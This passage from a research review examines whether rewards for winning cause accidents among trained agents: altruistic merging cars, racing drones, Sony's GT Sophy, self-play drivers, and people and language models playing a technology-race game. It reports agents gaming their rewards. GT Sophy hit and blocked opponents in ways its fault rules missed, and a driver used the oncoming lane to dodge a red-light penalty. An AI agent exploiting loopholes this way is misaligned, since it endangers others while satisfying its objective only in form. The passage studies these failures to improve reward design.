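| Merges that made a driver brake hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Car behind on course to hit the merging car within 10 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merging car on course to hit the car ahead within 10 seconds | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The selfish car tended to pull out in front of faster traffic, so the driver behind had to avoid a collision. The completely altruistic car spared the driver behind but often came up too fast on the car in front and had to brake. At 45 degrees, the car did reasonably well at avoiding both problems.

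One collision in 100 merges is too few to distinguish from none, and the difference between two and seven cases of hard braking could also be chance. All three cars faced the same 20-point penalty for a crash, so even the selfish one had a strong reason to avoid collisions. The experiment therefore mostly shows how concern for others affects near misses when crashes are already penalized.

It also shows that altruistic driving need not be slow. The selfish car merged at the lowest average speed, while the altruistic ones came closer to the traffic's speed of about 26 metres per second. Merging safely can mean accelerating to match the other cars, so a rule that simply penalised speed could make merging less safe.

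### Accidents that the reward does not explain

Some crashes in these experiments depended on what the cars could see or had learned to expect. In a separate comparison, Toghi and colleagues changed only the information given to the cars, not how much the cars valued others, and found modest improvements. Telling the cars which nearby vehicles were automated cut the share of drives with a crash from 10.4 to 8.9 per cent. Including the merging vehicle in what they observed cut failed merges from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent and crashes from 9.2 to 8.3 per cent.

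Altruistic cars can also perform badly when they meet drivers unlike those they trained with. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained altruistic cars among simulated human drivers who were cautious, moderate, aggressive or a mixture. Cars trained among cautious drivers did badly among aggressive ones. These cars were still as altruistic as before, but the researchers think they had learned to rely on humans to make room. Training among moderate or mixed drivers prepared the cars better.

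Altruism in the automated cars made more difference when the human drivers were aggressive, because cautious drivers often let the merging vehicle in anyway. A rule that made automated cars more considerate would therefore help most where human drivers are most aggressive.

Valiente and colleagues also added a safety check that estimates how soon each action would lead to a collision and blocks those that look too dangerous. Cars with the check crashed less than earlier designs, especially among aggressive drivers. Because the designs also differed in other ways, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the check. The check offers a way to prevent some accidents without first deciding how much weight a car should give to others' interests.

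These driving experiments, all from 2021 to 2024, tested fairly small neural networks in simple simulated traffic. Their crash rates are therefore early evidence about one way of designing rewards and do not describe cars now on the road.

### Will owners accept it?

Toghi and colleagues found that both automated and human-driven vehicles travelled farther on average when some automated cars slowed down to make room than when the automated cars were selfish. The delay spread only to a limited group of vehicles behind. Some of the gain may reflect fewer crashes, since a crashed car travels no farther, but owners benefit from that too. These results partly answer the objection that people who buy a car to get to work may not want it to give way to strangers.

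Although altruistic cars bring an average gain, an individual owner would do better still if everyone else's car were altruistic and their own were selfish. In the merge example, an owner who switches from a 45-degree car to a selfish one gains 3 points whichever kind the other owner has. Choosing which car to buy is therefore the same prisoner's dilemma as choosing how to drive it.

When only one of the four cars on the simulated highway was altruistic, about three-quarters of merges still failed. If a manufacturer offered altruistic driving as an option, its first customers would therefore accept a disadvantage with almost no benefit to anyone.

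A company that runs a large fleet has more reason to act because it gains when its own cars make room for each other, but this may not help anyone else. Toghi and colleagues tested cars that gave weight to other automated vehicles but none to human drivers. Most attempts by a human driver to merge onto the highway failed, as they had with purely selfish cars.

A regulator could require a minimum angle for every car, which would remove the advantage of buying a selfish one. But inspectors would find this hard to check, because the angle exists only in the reward used for training, and a company could retrain the car with a different angle in a later update. A test of how cars behave in standard merges would be easier to enforce.

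Contracts address the owner's objection more directly, because any car can refuse one and a car that gives way gets paid. But the ambulance in Emergency Merge had to pay the cars that were holding it up, and some owners may feel they should not have to pay other people to drive considerately. Cars from competing companies would also need to agree on a price in the few seconds before a merge.

Owners may more readily accept a car that keeps its distance than one that is trained to weigh strangers' interests. Lowering the aggressiveness weight in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* would make a car keep its distance without using another driver's reward. This would also protect the car's passengers, but it would not lead the car to make room for others when its passengers didn't benefit.

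Owners also would not have to accept a car that values a stranger's time as much as theirs. In the merge example, the cars stop racing once each gives the other's points a little over 43 per cent of the weight it gives its own.

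## Racing drones and simulated cars: chosen risk or poor anticipation

The fourth premise is that accidents come from risks that agents choose, not from failing to anticipate each other. Better information about nearby vehicles slightly reduced crashes among the merging cars, without changing how much weight they gave other drivers. Drone racing is a harder test of the premise because speed is rewarded throughout the race and crashes are common. If the premise holds, drones that race equally hard should crash about equally often, whatever opponents they trained against.

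### Five ways to train a racing drone

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to fly three laps of a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven gates. The drones learned in simulation and then flew real races at up to 22 metres a second.

A drone earned reward fifty times a second for getting closer to the next gate, and a little more for a better position in the race. It lost reward for rotating fast and for coming within 20 centimetres of another drone. A collision brought a penalty and usually ended the race for both drones.

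The reward for position was very small. At about five seconds a lap, progress earned a drone roughly 15 points a second, while holding first place instead of last in a four-drone race added less than 0.4. The direct penalty for hitting another drone at 20 metres a second was only about 1.2 points, but the drone also lost everything it would have earned by flying on. Removing the reward for being ahead would therefore leave most of the reward for speed in place.

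Geles and colleagues compared five training methods. Drones trained alone never met an opponent in training and could not detect one in a race. In independent training, four drones learned at the same time, each with its own controller. In fictitious self-play, a drone learned by racing earlier versions of itself. In league play, a drone raced earlier versions of itself three-quarters of the time and otherwise raced opponents from a fixed pool of 20, with four drones trained alone and sixteen from independent training. The fifth method was league play with a cruder way of giving the controller information about opponents.

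### What happened when the drones met

The researchers took four versions of the controller from each method and simulated 64,000 four-drone races, running each of 1,000 line-ups 64 times from varied starting positions. In separate races, each drone flew against copies of itself.

| Training | Average lap in the mixed races | Four-drone races against copies |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
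| Independent | 5.02 s | About 60% of the course completed |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 90% completed |
| League play | 4.96 s | About 90% completed |

League drones also completed more of the course than any others in the mixed races, where drones trained alone usually failed to finish. In races against copies of themselves, averaged over fields of one to eight drones, drones trained alone had a crash rate of 77.99 per cent, compared with 23.30 per cent for league drones. The league drones still earned reward for speed and position, and were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower.

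Most crashes in the mixed races were collisions with opponents, and few involved gates or walls. Collisions by drones trained alone are hard to call a chosen risk. When four copies raced together, they all took the same fastest line to the first gate, and none could see the others. A larger collision penalty would not have taught them to avoid other drones, because they never met any in training.

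Training alone and league play differ in several ways, including whether the penalty for flying close to a rival ever applies. Independent training gives a cleaner comparison, because those drones could see their opponents and Geles and colleagues describe a single reward function for racing against others. Four drones that had learned together almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line around the track. When copies of one of them raced each other, they completed only about 60 per cent of the course. They had the same reward as before and could still see their rivals, but the rivals no longer flew where the drone had learned to expect them.

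League play reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. With eight drones on the track, twice the number in training, drones trained this way completed 56 per cent of the course. How a controller received information also affected performance. In the cruder version of league play, drones hit gates more often than they hit opponents.

To see what the league drones had learned, Geles and colleagues examined the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. The estimates were low near other drones and along the paths those drones were about to take. This is the pattern anticipation should produce, and no one programmed a rule for it.

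Drones can also fail to anticipate physical effects. In a separate test, one drone flew in circles half a metre below another, whose rotors pushed turbulent air downwards. A lower drone trained without this turbulence drifted behind and into it. One trained with it sped up to get clear, so the faster action was also safer in this test.

### Why the fastest drones still won

In the mixed races, drones trained alone crashed most often but also took the largest share of first places. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only first place counts, these drones' extra wins may outweigh their crashes.

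Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can enter either a fast drone that wins 40 per cent of races and finishes 45 per cent, or a careful one that wins 25 per cent and finishes 90 per cent. If only the winner scores, and gets 100 points, the fast drone averages 40 points per race and the careful one 25. If every finisher gets 25 points instead, the fast drone averages about 11 and the careful one 22.5. The team would switch to the careful drone under the second rule, even though neither drone's controller had changed.

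The gain from racing can therefore cause accidents that no drone chose, because a team may enter the drone trained alone for its win rate, knowing that it takes risks it cannot detect. Changing the prize would affect those accidents by influencing which controller the team chooses. Teams would also have a reason to consider each other's choices, because a drone that ignores its rivals does well only while they keep out of its way.

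Designers can also adjust the balance between speed and safety during training. In a supplementary test, Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient that scales the penalties for approaching and hitting opponents. Raising it made flight slower but safer. At the chosen value of 0.01, league drones racing copies of themselves completed over 89 per cent of the course. Some of the risk therefore depends on the reward, even in drones that have learned to anticipate each other. However, the test did not change the reward for being ahead.

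### A champion under pressure

Geles and colleagues also raced the league drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. Flying alone, he completed all ten of his runs. In five races against one drone, he completed 53 per cent of the course on average, while the drone completed 100 per cent. In four races against three drones, he completed 58 per cent and the drones 92 per cent.

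Schaepper usually trailed, and he tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind early pushes pilots onto riskier lines. That fits the idea of chosen risk, and Fernández Domingos and Han named the same tendency in the title of their race experiment. But he also said that several drones flying close together made it harder to anticipate them and plan a pass, so poor anticipation may also have contributed.

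Nine races by one pilot are too few to measure either effect. The conditions also differed, since a motion-capture system gave the drones every rival's position and speed, while Schaepper flew using the view from his drone's camera. The drones were usually ahead, so the races provide little evidence of how they behave when they are losing to a person.

### Drones rewarded for being ahead

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, gave a much larger reward for being ahead. Their two drones earned nothing for progress between gates. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and 0.1 for each moment of contact. Each lap had six gate passages on both tracks, so a drone that led throughout earned 110 points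 a lap and one that followed earned 30, before small deductions for abrupt turns.

This reward produced fast flight, overtaking and blocking, although it had no terms for them. It also led to some avoidable danger. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it approached a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, where the rival crashed into the frame. The leading drone gained from this manoeuvre.

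The drones also slowed down when they had nothing more to gain from speed. On the more complex track, a drone reached 9.9 metres a second against a live opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed. Its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4, and it took a safer path. Once the rival was out, the bonus for leading was certain and going faster could not increase it. This supports the first and third premises, since the same controller took less risk once racing no longer increased its reward. It needed no retraining, presumably because it had already met crashed opponents during training. Pasumarti and colleagues report the change in speed and path but not how many crashes this change prevented.

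In real flights, drones rewarded for leading crashed less often than drones trained alone to follow the track as fast as possible. But only the drones rewarded for leading had trained with a rival or could see one, so the reward alone may not explain the difference.

Three other crashes had little to do with pressure to win. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their drones against a differently trained opponent that flew badly outside the simulator. All three real races ended in a draw because both drones crashed. The competitive drone crashed once at the start, as both rushed for the same gate, and twice when it had a clear lead. The researchers blame the opponent's behaviour, which was unlike anything in training. In simulation, too, the competitive drone's win rate fell when opponents hit it or flew erratically.

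### Chicken

The rush for the first gate resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose two cars reach a gap that only one can enter. Each cell gives the first car's payoff and then the second's, and the numbers are again invented.

| | Second car yields | Second car pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First car yields | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| First car pushes | 10, 0 | −20, −20 |

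In a prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe is the best action whatever the rival does. In chicken, the best action is to push if the rival yields and to yield if it pushes. A car should push here only if it thinks its rival is less than 20 per cent likely to push. If each car pushes at random one time in five, neither can do better by changing, and they collide in 4 per cent of meetings.

Such a collision is hard to classify as either chosen risk or bad prediction. Each car would have yielded if it had known the other would push, so by the test at the start of this report, the crash came from bad prediction. But neither would have pushed without the chance of gaining 5 points. If a rule split the 10 points equally whoever went first, pushing would never earn more than yielding, and it would leave a car 25 points worse off whenever the rival also pushed. Changing the reward can therefore prevent some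 accidents that better prediction would also have prevented.

A penalty on only one car has a different effect. If its designers raise its loss in a collision from 20 points to 200, it will push only when the chance that its rival pushes is below about 2.4 per cent. A rival that learns this can push every time and collect 10 points, while the cautious car gets nothing. The two never collide, but the cautious car's owner has a strong incentive to make it less cautious. If a rule raised the loss to 200 for both cars, each would push about 2.4 per cent of the time and they would collide in only about 0.06 per cent of meetings.

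### Collision penalties in a racing game

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to penalise GT Sophy, an agent that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo, for collisions. The first version lost reward in every collision, including those its opponents caused. It braked too readily and sometimes let other cars past, which opponents could have learned to exploit. When Sony's researchers made the penalty very large, the agent pulled off the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

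They then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to judge fault, so they wrote rules based on conversations with race stewards. The agent found ways of hitting opponents that the rules did not cover. Just over a week before a public event in July 2021, it was pushing cars out of its way and blocking so aggressively that expert players said the stewards would disqualify it.

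The solution was a small penalty for every collision plus larger ones for collisions that the agent had probably caused. One of the larger penalties applied when the agent ran into the car in front, and it grew with the square of the speed difference. The small penalty closed the loopholes, and the larger ones discouraged clear offences without teaching the agent to avoid all other cars. At the July event, Sony's cars received two collision infractions and a warning, compared with one infraction for the human drivers. Sony's cars narrowly missed the top team score, but won a second event in October.

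The reward had changed, but by then the agent also had better information about nearby cars and had trained with better opponents, so it could drive close to others without hitting them. A penalty for every collision therefore no longer made it give way so much. An early version sensed opponents by their distance along a set of rays, which left blind spots and did not directly show whether a car was slowing down. The final version received a list of nearby cars ahead and behind.

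Sony AI also trained agents against three groups of opponents and then raced them against the October version. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had seen too little variety. Agents trained against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from everyone and raced poorly. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents scored best and caused the fewest unsporting collisions. As in the Zurich result, which came from a different kind of race, more varied opponents made agents safer without making them uncompetitive.

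### Selfish cars that still avoid crashes

Drivers compete for space even in ordinary traffic, where there is no prize for coming first. *Safe and Efficient Manoeuvring for Emergency Vehicles in Autonomous Traffic* (Parada, Candela and colleagues, 2022) simulated an emergency vehicle making its way through automated cars. In the cooperative version, every car's reward included the emergency vehicle's speed. In the competitive version, each vehicle had its own controller and was rewarded for its own speed and penalised for its own collisions. The collision penalty was 100 points, while the other parts of the reward ranged from 0 to 1.

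Neither version produced collisions in testing. The selfish cars did not move aside, so the emergency vehicle had to keep overtaking, which slowed it down and raised its risk of a collision. As in the contract experiments, sharing rewards helped the vehicle get through. But the cars did not need shared rewards to avoid crashing, because each car already stood to lose far more from a crash than it could gain.

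Making cars more averse to risk slowed them sharply. In a separate test with 30 cooperative vehicles, Parada and colleagues varied the weight given to a risk index that rises when vehicles are too close to stop safely. With no weight on risk, the emergency vehicle averaged 27.8 metres a second and the collision rate was 3.9. Half weight slowed it to 18.9 metres a second but left the collision rate almost unchanged at 4.0. Full weight cut the rate to 0.8, with wide variation between runs, but all the vehicles then drove at close to the minimum speed of 7 metres a second.

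### Road rules that nobody wrote

Drivers can avoid collisions without slowing to a crawl if each knows what the others will do. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) studied how simulated cars might develop such expectations. Each car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. In a collision, both cars lost the point, whoever caused it. Other, smaller penalties encouraged speed and smooth driving.

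The cars learned to keep to lanes, stop at traffic signals and let the first car at an intersection leave first, which they did about 85 per cent of the time. They kept a safe distance from the car in front 98.45 per cent of the time, compared with 99.56 per cent in a set of recorded human driving. Each car received the traffic signal as one of three numbers with no meaning attached, so the researchers had to work out from its behaviour which number it was treating as red.

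These habits depended on how well the cars could see and how crowded the roads were. A car with a clear view could often cross safely on red. When Pal and colleagues made the sensors less reliable, cars obeyed signals more and kept to lanes more consistently, but they learned badly when three-quarters of the sensor readings were missing. With a convention, a car can predict what others will probably do even when it can't see them well. The independently trained drones lacked this kind of knowledge when they met unfamiliar drones.

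This is weaker evidence about competition because the cars were not true rivals. They all used the same controller, and training maximised their total reward. The result shows that conventions can prevent collisions between agents that all aim to arrive quickly, but separately owned cars might settle on different conventions.

### Driving among copies and strangers

Developers have since applied self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, to driving on a much larger scale. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that training gets harder automatically, because each improvement in the driver also improves the traffic around it. The best-known example is Gigaflow. According to Sisask et al., its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car hit something or left the road.

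That figure comes from self-play, and driving among copies can hide the problem that the Zurich drones had with unfamiliar opponents. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested drivers both against copies and against cars controlled by a standard formula for following traffic. With a simple reward, at-fault collisions were close to zero among copies but about ten times as frequent among the formula-controlled cars. More training brought no steady improvement. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that drivers that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

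More varied experience helps. The table gives results from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) for drivers in formula-controlled traffic.

| Maps used in self-play | Collision rate without human data |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 100 | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% |

Increasing the number of maps from 10 to 1,000 cut collisions by more than three-quarters. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data lowered the collision rate from 46.6 to 36.6 per cent with 10 maps, and from 34.6 to 22.4 per cent with 100. Three hours of data worked slightly worse than 30 minutes. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* found that its drivers coped only partly with unfamiliar scenes but performed almost perfectly in them after a few more minutes of training.

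Developers can also vary the reward to create a mix of drivers in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points to Gigaflow's randomly varied rewards, which Sisask and colleagues copied, as a way to let every driver learn among both cautious and reckless ones. This change of reward reduces accidents by making the training traffic more like the unfamiliar drivers a car will later meet, rather than by weakening any driver's incentive to get ahead.

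Sisask and colleagues offer a rare look at individual collisions, from tests of their own self-play drivers in a separate simulator with the penalties set to their highest training values. Their better driver had 15 collisions with other vehicles. Three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, two happened when it failed to give way at a four-way stop, and five were side-swipes. In the other five, another car hit it from behind three times, another car caused a head-on collision, and one route began with the cars already touching. Even if the driver knowingly risked all of the first ten, a perfect change to its reward could not have directly prevented the other five.

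Too much caution also caused problems. Sometimes the driver pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both stopped and stayed there, blocking the road. This is the outcome of chicken when both players yield and nothing determines who should go first. The driver also sometimes used the oncoming lane to avoid crossing the line where it would have lost points for running a red light, much as Sony's agent had found gaps in the rules on fault.

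### Which accidents a change of reward can reach

Removing the reward for racing most directly affects risks that an agent can see but still has a reason to take. The blocking drone is the clearest case, because it would gain nothing by forcing a rival wide if the lead had no value. Removing the reward could also affect crashes in a game of chicken and the extra speed that a drone carries only while its opponent is still flying.

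Removing the reward for risky racing would have done little to prevent crashes among drones that could not see each other, or among drones that had a clear lead but crashed because an opponent behaved strangely. Slower flight might have given the drones in the lead more time to react, but much of the Zurich drones' speed came from their reward for progress, which would have remained.

The penalty for crashing should stay even if the prize is removed. League play worked by combining that penalty with opponents varied enough to be hard to predict. The independently trained drones looked almost perfect until their partners changed, which is a reason to test agents against unfamiliar opponents before concluding that a new reward has made them safe.

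None of these studies measured how much each cause contributes. Geles and colleagues varied the penalty for flying close but not the reward for position, which was so small that removing it would probably have changed little. Pasumarti and colleagues' drones would be a better test, because leading a whole lap was worth 80 points more than following. Researchers could award the same points for a gate or a lap whichever drone was ahead, retrain the drones with the same opponents, and count the crashes in races against both familiar and unfamiliar rivals.

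## The same race played by people and by language models

The racing drones that slowed down after their rival crashed had learned in training that speed earned extra points only when it kept them ahead. People and language models usually enter a contest without that kind of training, so it is less certain that they would change their behaviour when racing no longer brings a gain, as the third premise requires. Two studies from the summer of 2026 put people and language models through the same race, in which Unsafe is the faster action, the player in front wins 100 points and a setback can wipe out the winner's earnings. Both studies varied the risk of a setback but never the prize, so evidence on what happens when the reward for racing shrinks has to come from other experiments.

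### People racing in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. The software paired participants at random, and each played a company racing to develop a technology first. After every round, players saw what their rival had done, how far each had progressed and how much risk each had built up. Participants had to pass a comprehension test within five attempts to take part, and 27 people failed.

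The 100-point prize was worth £2. Two players who stayed Safe for nine rounds would each earn £1.18. If both always played Unsafe, they would average 54p each when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 14p when it was 90 per cent.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. But after the first round, people chose Unsafe about equally often, 55.8 per cent of the time at the lower risk and 56.4 per cent at the higher one. The samples were too small to detect a slight difference, but the results make it unlikely that the higher risk reduced Unsafe choices by more than about 10 percentage points.

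The researchers had also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how often they later played Unsafe. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, whichever gamble people had picked, they played Unsafe between 49 and 62 per cent of the time on average. People who avoid risk elsewhere may therefore still take risks in a race, although a single choice between small gambles is a rough measure of attitude to risk.

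Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, because a revised version of their model predicted clearer differences there. This group chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, significantly more than both other groups in simple comparisons of participants' averages. But those comparisons treat the two players in a pair as independent, although each was reacting to the other. In regressions that allow for the pairing, the differences are not significant. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Nationality did not predict Unsafe play, so that imbalance may not matter much.

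### Reacting to a rival

The study's other findings about people are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. They used 2,888 decisions to examine what came before an Unsafe choice.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If a player had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (a coefficient of 0.607, with a p-value of 0.002). That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. In the regression that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own overall level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that settled early into racing, rather than from replies to the latest move.

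The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This result is no longer statistically significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler regression that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position.

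However, these regressions could also miss a real effect. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to race from the start. Pham and colleagues calculate that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment would have to give some players an unearned lead to separate the effect of a player's position from that of earlier choices.

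Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but they acknowledge that they held it constant. They could test the idea by running the same game with the prize split equally. If people responded as the earlier calculation assumed, the two players together would go from 18 Unsafe rounds to none at a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

### Experiments that changed the contest

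Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied two-player contests in which one player could start with a lead and both chose between a safe strategy and a risky one. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) report in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* that the players who were behind in these contests tended to take more risk. This is better evidence that falling behind increases risk-taking, because the lead was a head start rather than a result of earlier risks. It also fits the drone champion's crashes when he was trailing.

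Risk-taking in Nieken and Sliwka's tournaments also depended on how closely the outcomes of the two players' gambles were linked. If both gambles always succeed or fail together, the leader can stay ahead by copying the other player's gamble, so the trailing player needs a gamble that can succeed when the leader's fails.

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, varied how strongly performance determined the winner and compared groups of two and eight players. Each player chose how many of 100 boxes to open. One box held a red chip, so opening 40 boxes carried a 40 per cent risk of finding it. The rest held green chips, which improved a player's chance of winning a 1,000-point prize. Finding the red chip destroyed all the player's green chips and deducted 50 points.

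Under one rule, a player's chance of winning was proportional to their number of green chips, so a player with 60 chips had a 60 per cent chance of beating a player with 40. Under the other, whoever had the most chips always won. The table shows how many boxes players opened on average and how many theory predicted.

| Players | Chance in proportion to chips: predicted | Observed | Most chips wins: predicted | Observed |
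|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 37.7 |
| Eight | 38 | 34.8 | 61.0 | 51.0 |

With eight players, the stricter contest led people to open about 16 more boxes. With two players, it made almost no difference, although theory predicted an increase of 20. Making a contest less sensitive to small leads, the remedy that follows from Polborn's model, therefore reduced risk in the larger groups but not in pairs. One possible reason is that players in pairs faced the same opponent for all 20 rounds and may have quietly held back. Spadoni and Potters note that risk rose in the last three rounds of the stricter contests, as it would if this restraint were breaking down. The experiment had only six groups of eight under each rule.

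Embrey and colleagues came closer to removing the reward for racing. Each participant watched a number that began at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, with a fall more likely than a rise. In the contest, whoever stopped at the higher number won €1.50. If each move has a 45 per cent chance of being a rise, a player who waits until the number reaches 16 or 0 beats a rival who stops at once about 81 per cent of the time, even though waiting lowers the number on average. The contest therefore rewards waiting, which would otherwise be a bad gamble.

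The same people also did the task without a contest, where stopping immediately would have maximised their expected reward. They still took risks, in much the same pattern as before. When the number tended to fall very fast, they were less likely to stop at once than in the contest. But when it fell at a moderate rate, the contest seemed to give them an extra reason to continue.

Taking away the gain from beating a rival left much of the risk-taking in place, which is evidence against a simple version of the third premise. Embrey and colleagues suspect that some participants were drawn to the risk itself. That attraction could matter less for a company deciding how much safety testing to do than for someone watching a number move on a screen for small stakes.

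People may also copy risks that seem to have paid off. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran tournaments in which taking risks was never the best strategy. Players who took risks anyway mostly took more as the game went on, and the previous winner's choice strongly influenced what others did next. Players took less risk when there were fewer contestants or when the winners' choices were hidden. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as a way to discourage racing. Learning that a rival is holding back could have that effect, but this result suggests that learning that a reckless rival won could speed up the race.

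A rule-maker who shares out the prize money will still leave some of the gain from racing in place if competitors also value their standing for its own sake. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirchler and others in which finance professionals took more risk in response to both tournament incentives and rankings, while students did so only in response to tournament incentives.

### Seven language models in the same game

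Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the race, each against a copy of itself. The models received the rules, the current state of the race and both players' previous moves as text, and then chose an action. A separate program calculated the results. Each model played 30 races, ten at each level of risk.

Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 per cent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the highest. Most of the seven models are small, inexpensive versions, so they may not represent the strongest models.

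The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people, the five language models with published figures at each risk level, and an evolutionary model of the game. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
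| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, while neither OpenAI model showed a steady response. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at a 10 per cent risk and almost never at 90 per cent. Its overall rate implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60 per cent either. This pattern also earns two identical players the most, because racing together earns them more than playing Safe together only at the lowest of the three risks.

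A model playing against itself doesn't face a different kind of opponent that could take advantage of its restraint. The results therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 5 would still play Safe against a Gemini model that kept racing.

### Why the evolutionary prediction fails

The evolutionary model applies the imitation process of the earlier race models to four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival's last move, and start Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the strategy that starts Safe and then copies takes over the population. Against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind and so never faces a setback.

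Neither people nor any of the language models showed the predicted sharp drop in Unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 made a similar switch, but between 10 and 60 per cent. The prediction is fragile because Fernández Domingos and Han place the switch only just above 60 per cent, and a small change to the theoretical model could move it below that.

The prediction also assumes that players are very sensitive to payoffs. Its selection strength, β, is 2, which gives a player an 88 per cent chance of copying someone who earns one point more. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to lower β to 0.01 and allow more random experimentation. At that value, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more.

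That version comes much closer to the human figures, but the closer match does little to explain why people raced. If players picked among the four strategies at random, they would choose Unsafe exactly half of the time, which is already close to 56 per cent. The equilibrium calculated earlier, in which players fix their number of Unsafe rounds in advance, also gives a different prediction, with the pair's total falling only slightly between the two higher risks, from 18 Unsafe rounds to 15. People's failure to react to the higher risk therefore doesn't prove that they ignored their incentives.

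### Similar averages, different habits

GPT-5.4-nano raced about as often as people did, but in response to different things. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each group of players to predict the next choice from five facts about the race, and measured how much each fact contributed. The rival's previous move supplied 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, but 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people most closely, at 51 per cent. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on the gap between the players, and the level of risk was the most important fact for two of the Gemini models.

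These weights describe how well each fact predicts a choice, and they can mislead. The rival's last move appeared to account for 43 per cent of the weight for Claude Opus 5, but it mostly indicated the race's risk level, because both copies of the model did almost the same thing at each level. The human choices were also hard to predict from any of the five facts.

People varied much more than the models did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar races, they found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. If many competitors relied on the same model, they might all race or all hold back, whereas a similar number of people would probably include some who raced and some who held back.

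Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 per cent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew, although the theory of Han and colleagues suggests that larger groups would race more. However, larger groups also had different round payoffs and longer instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals.

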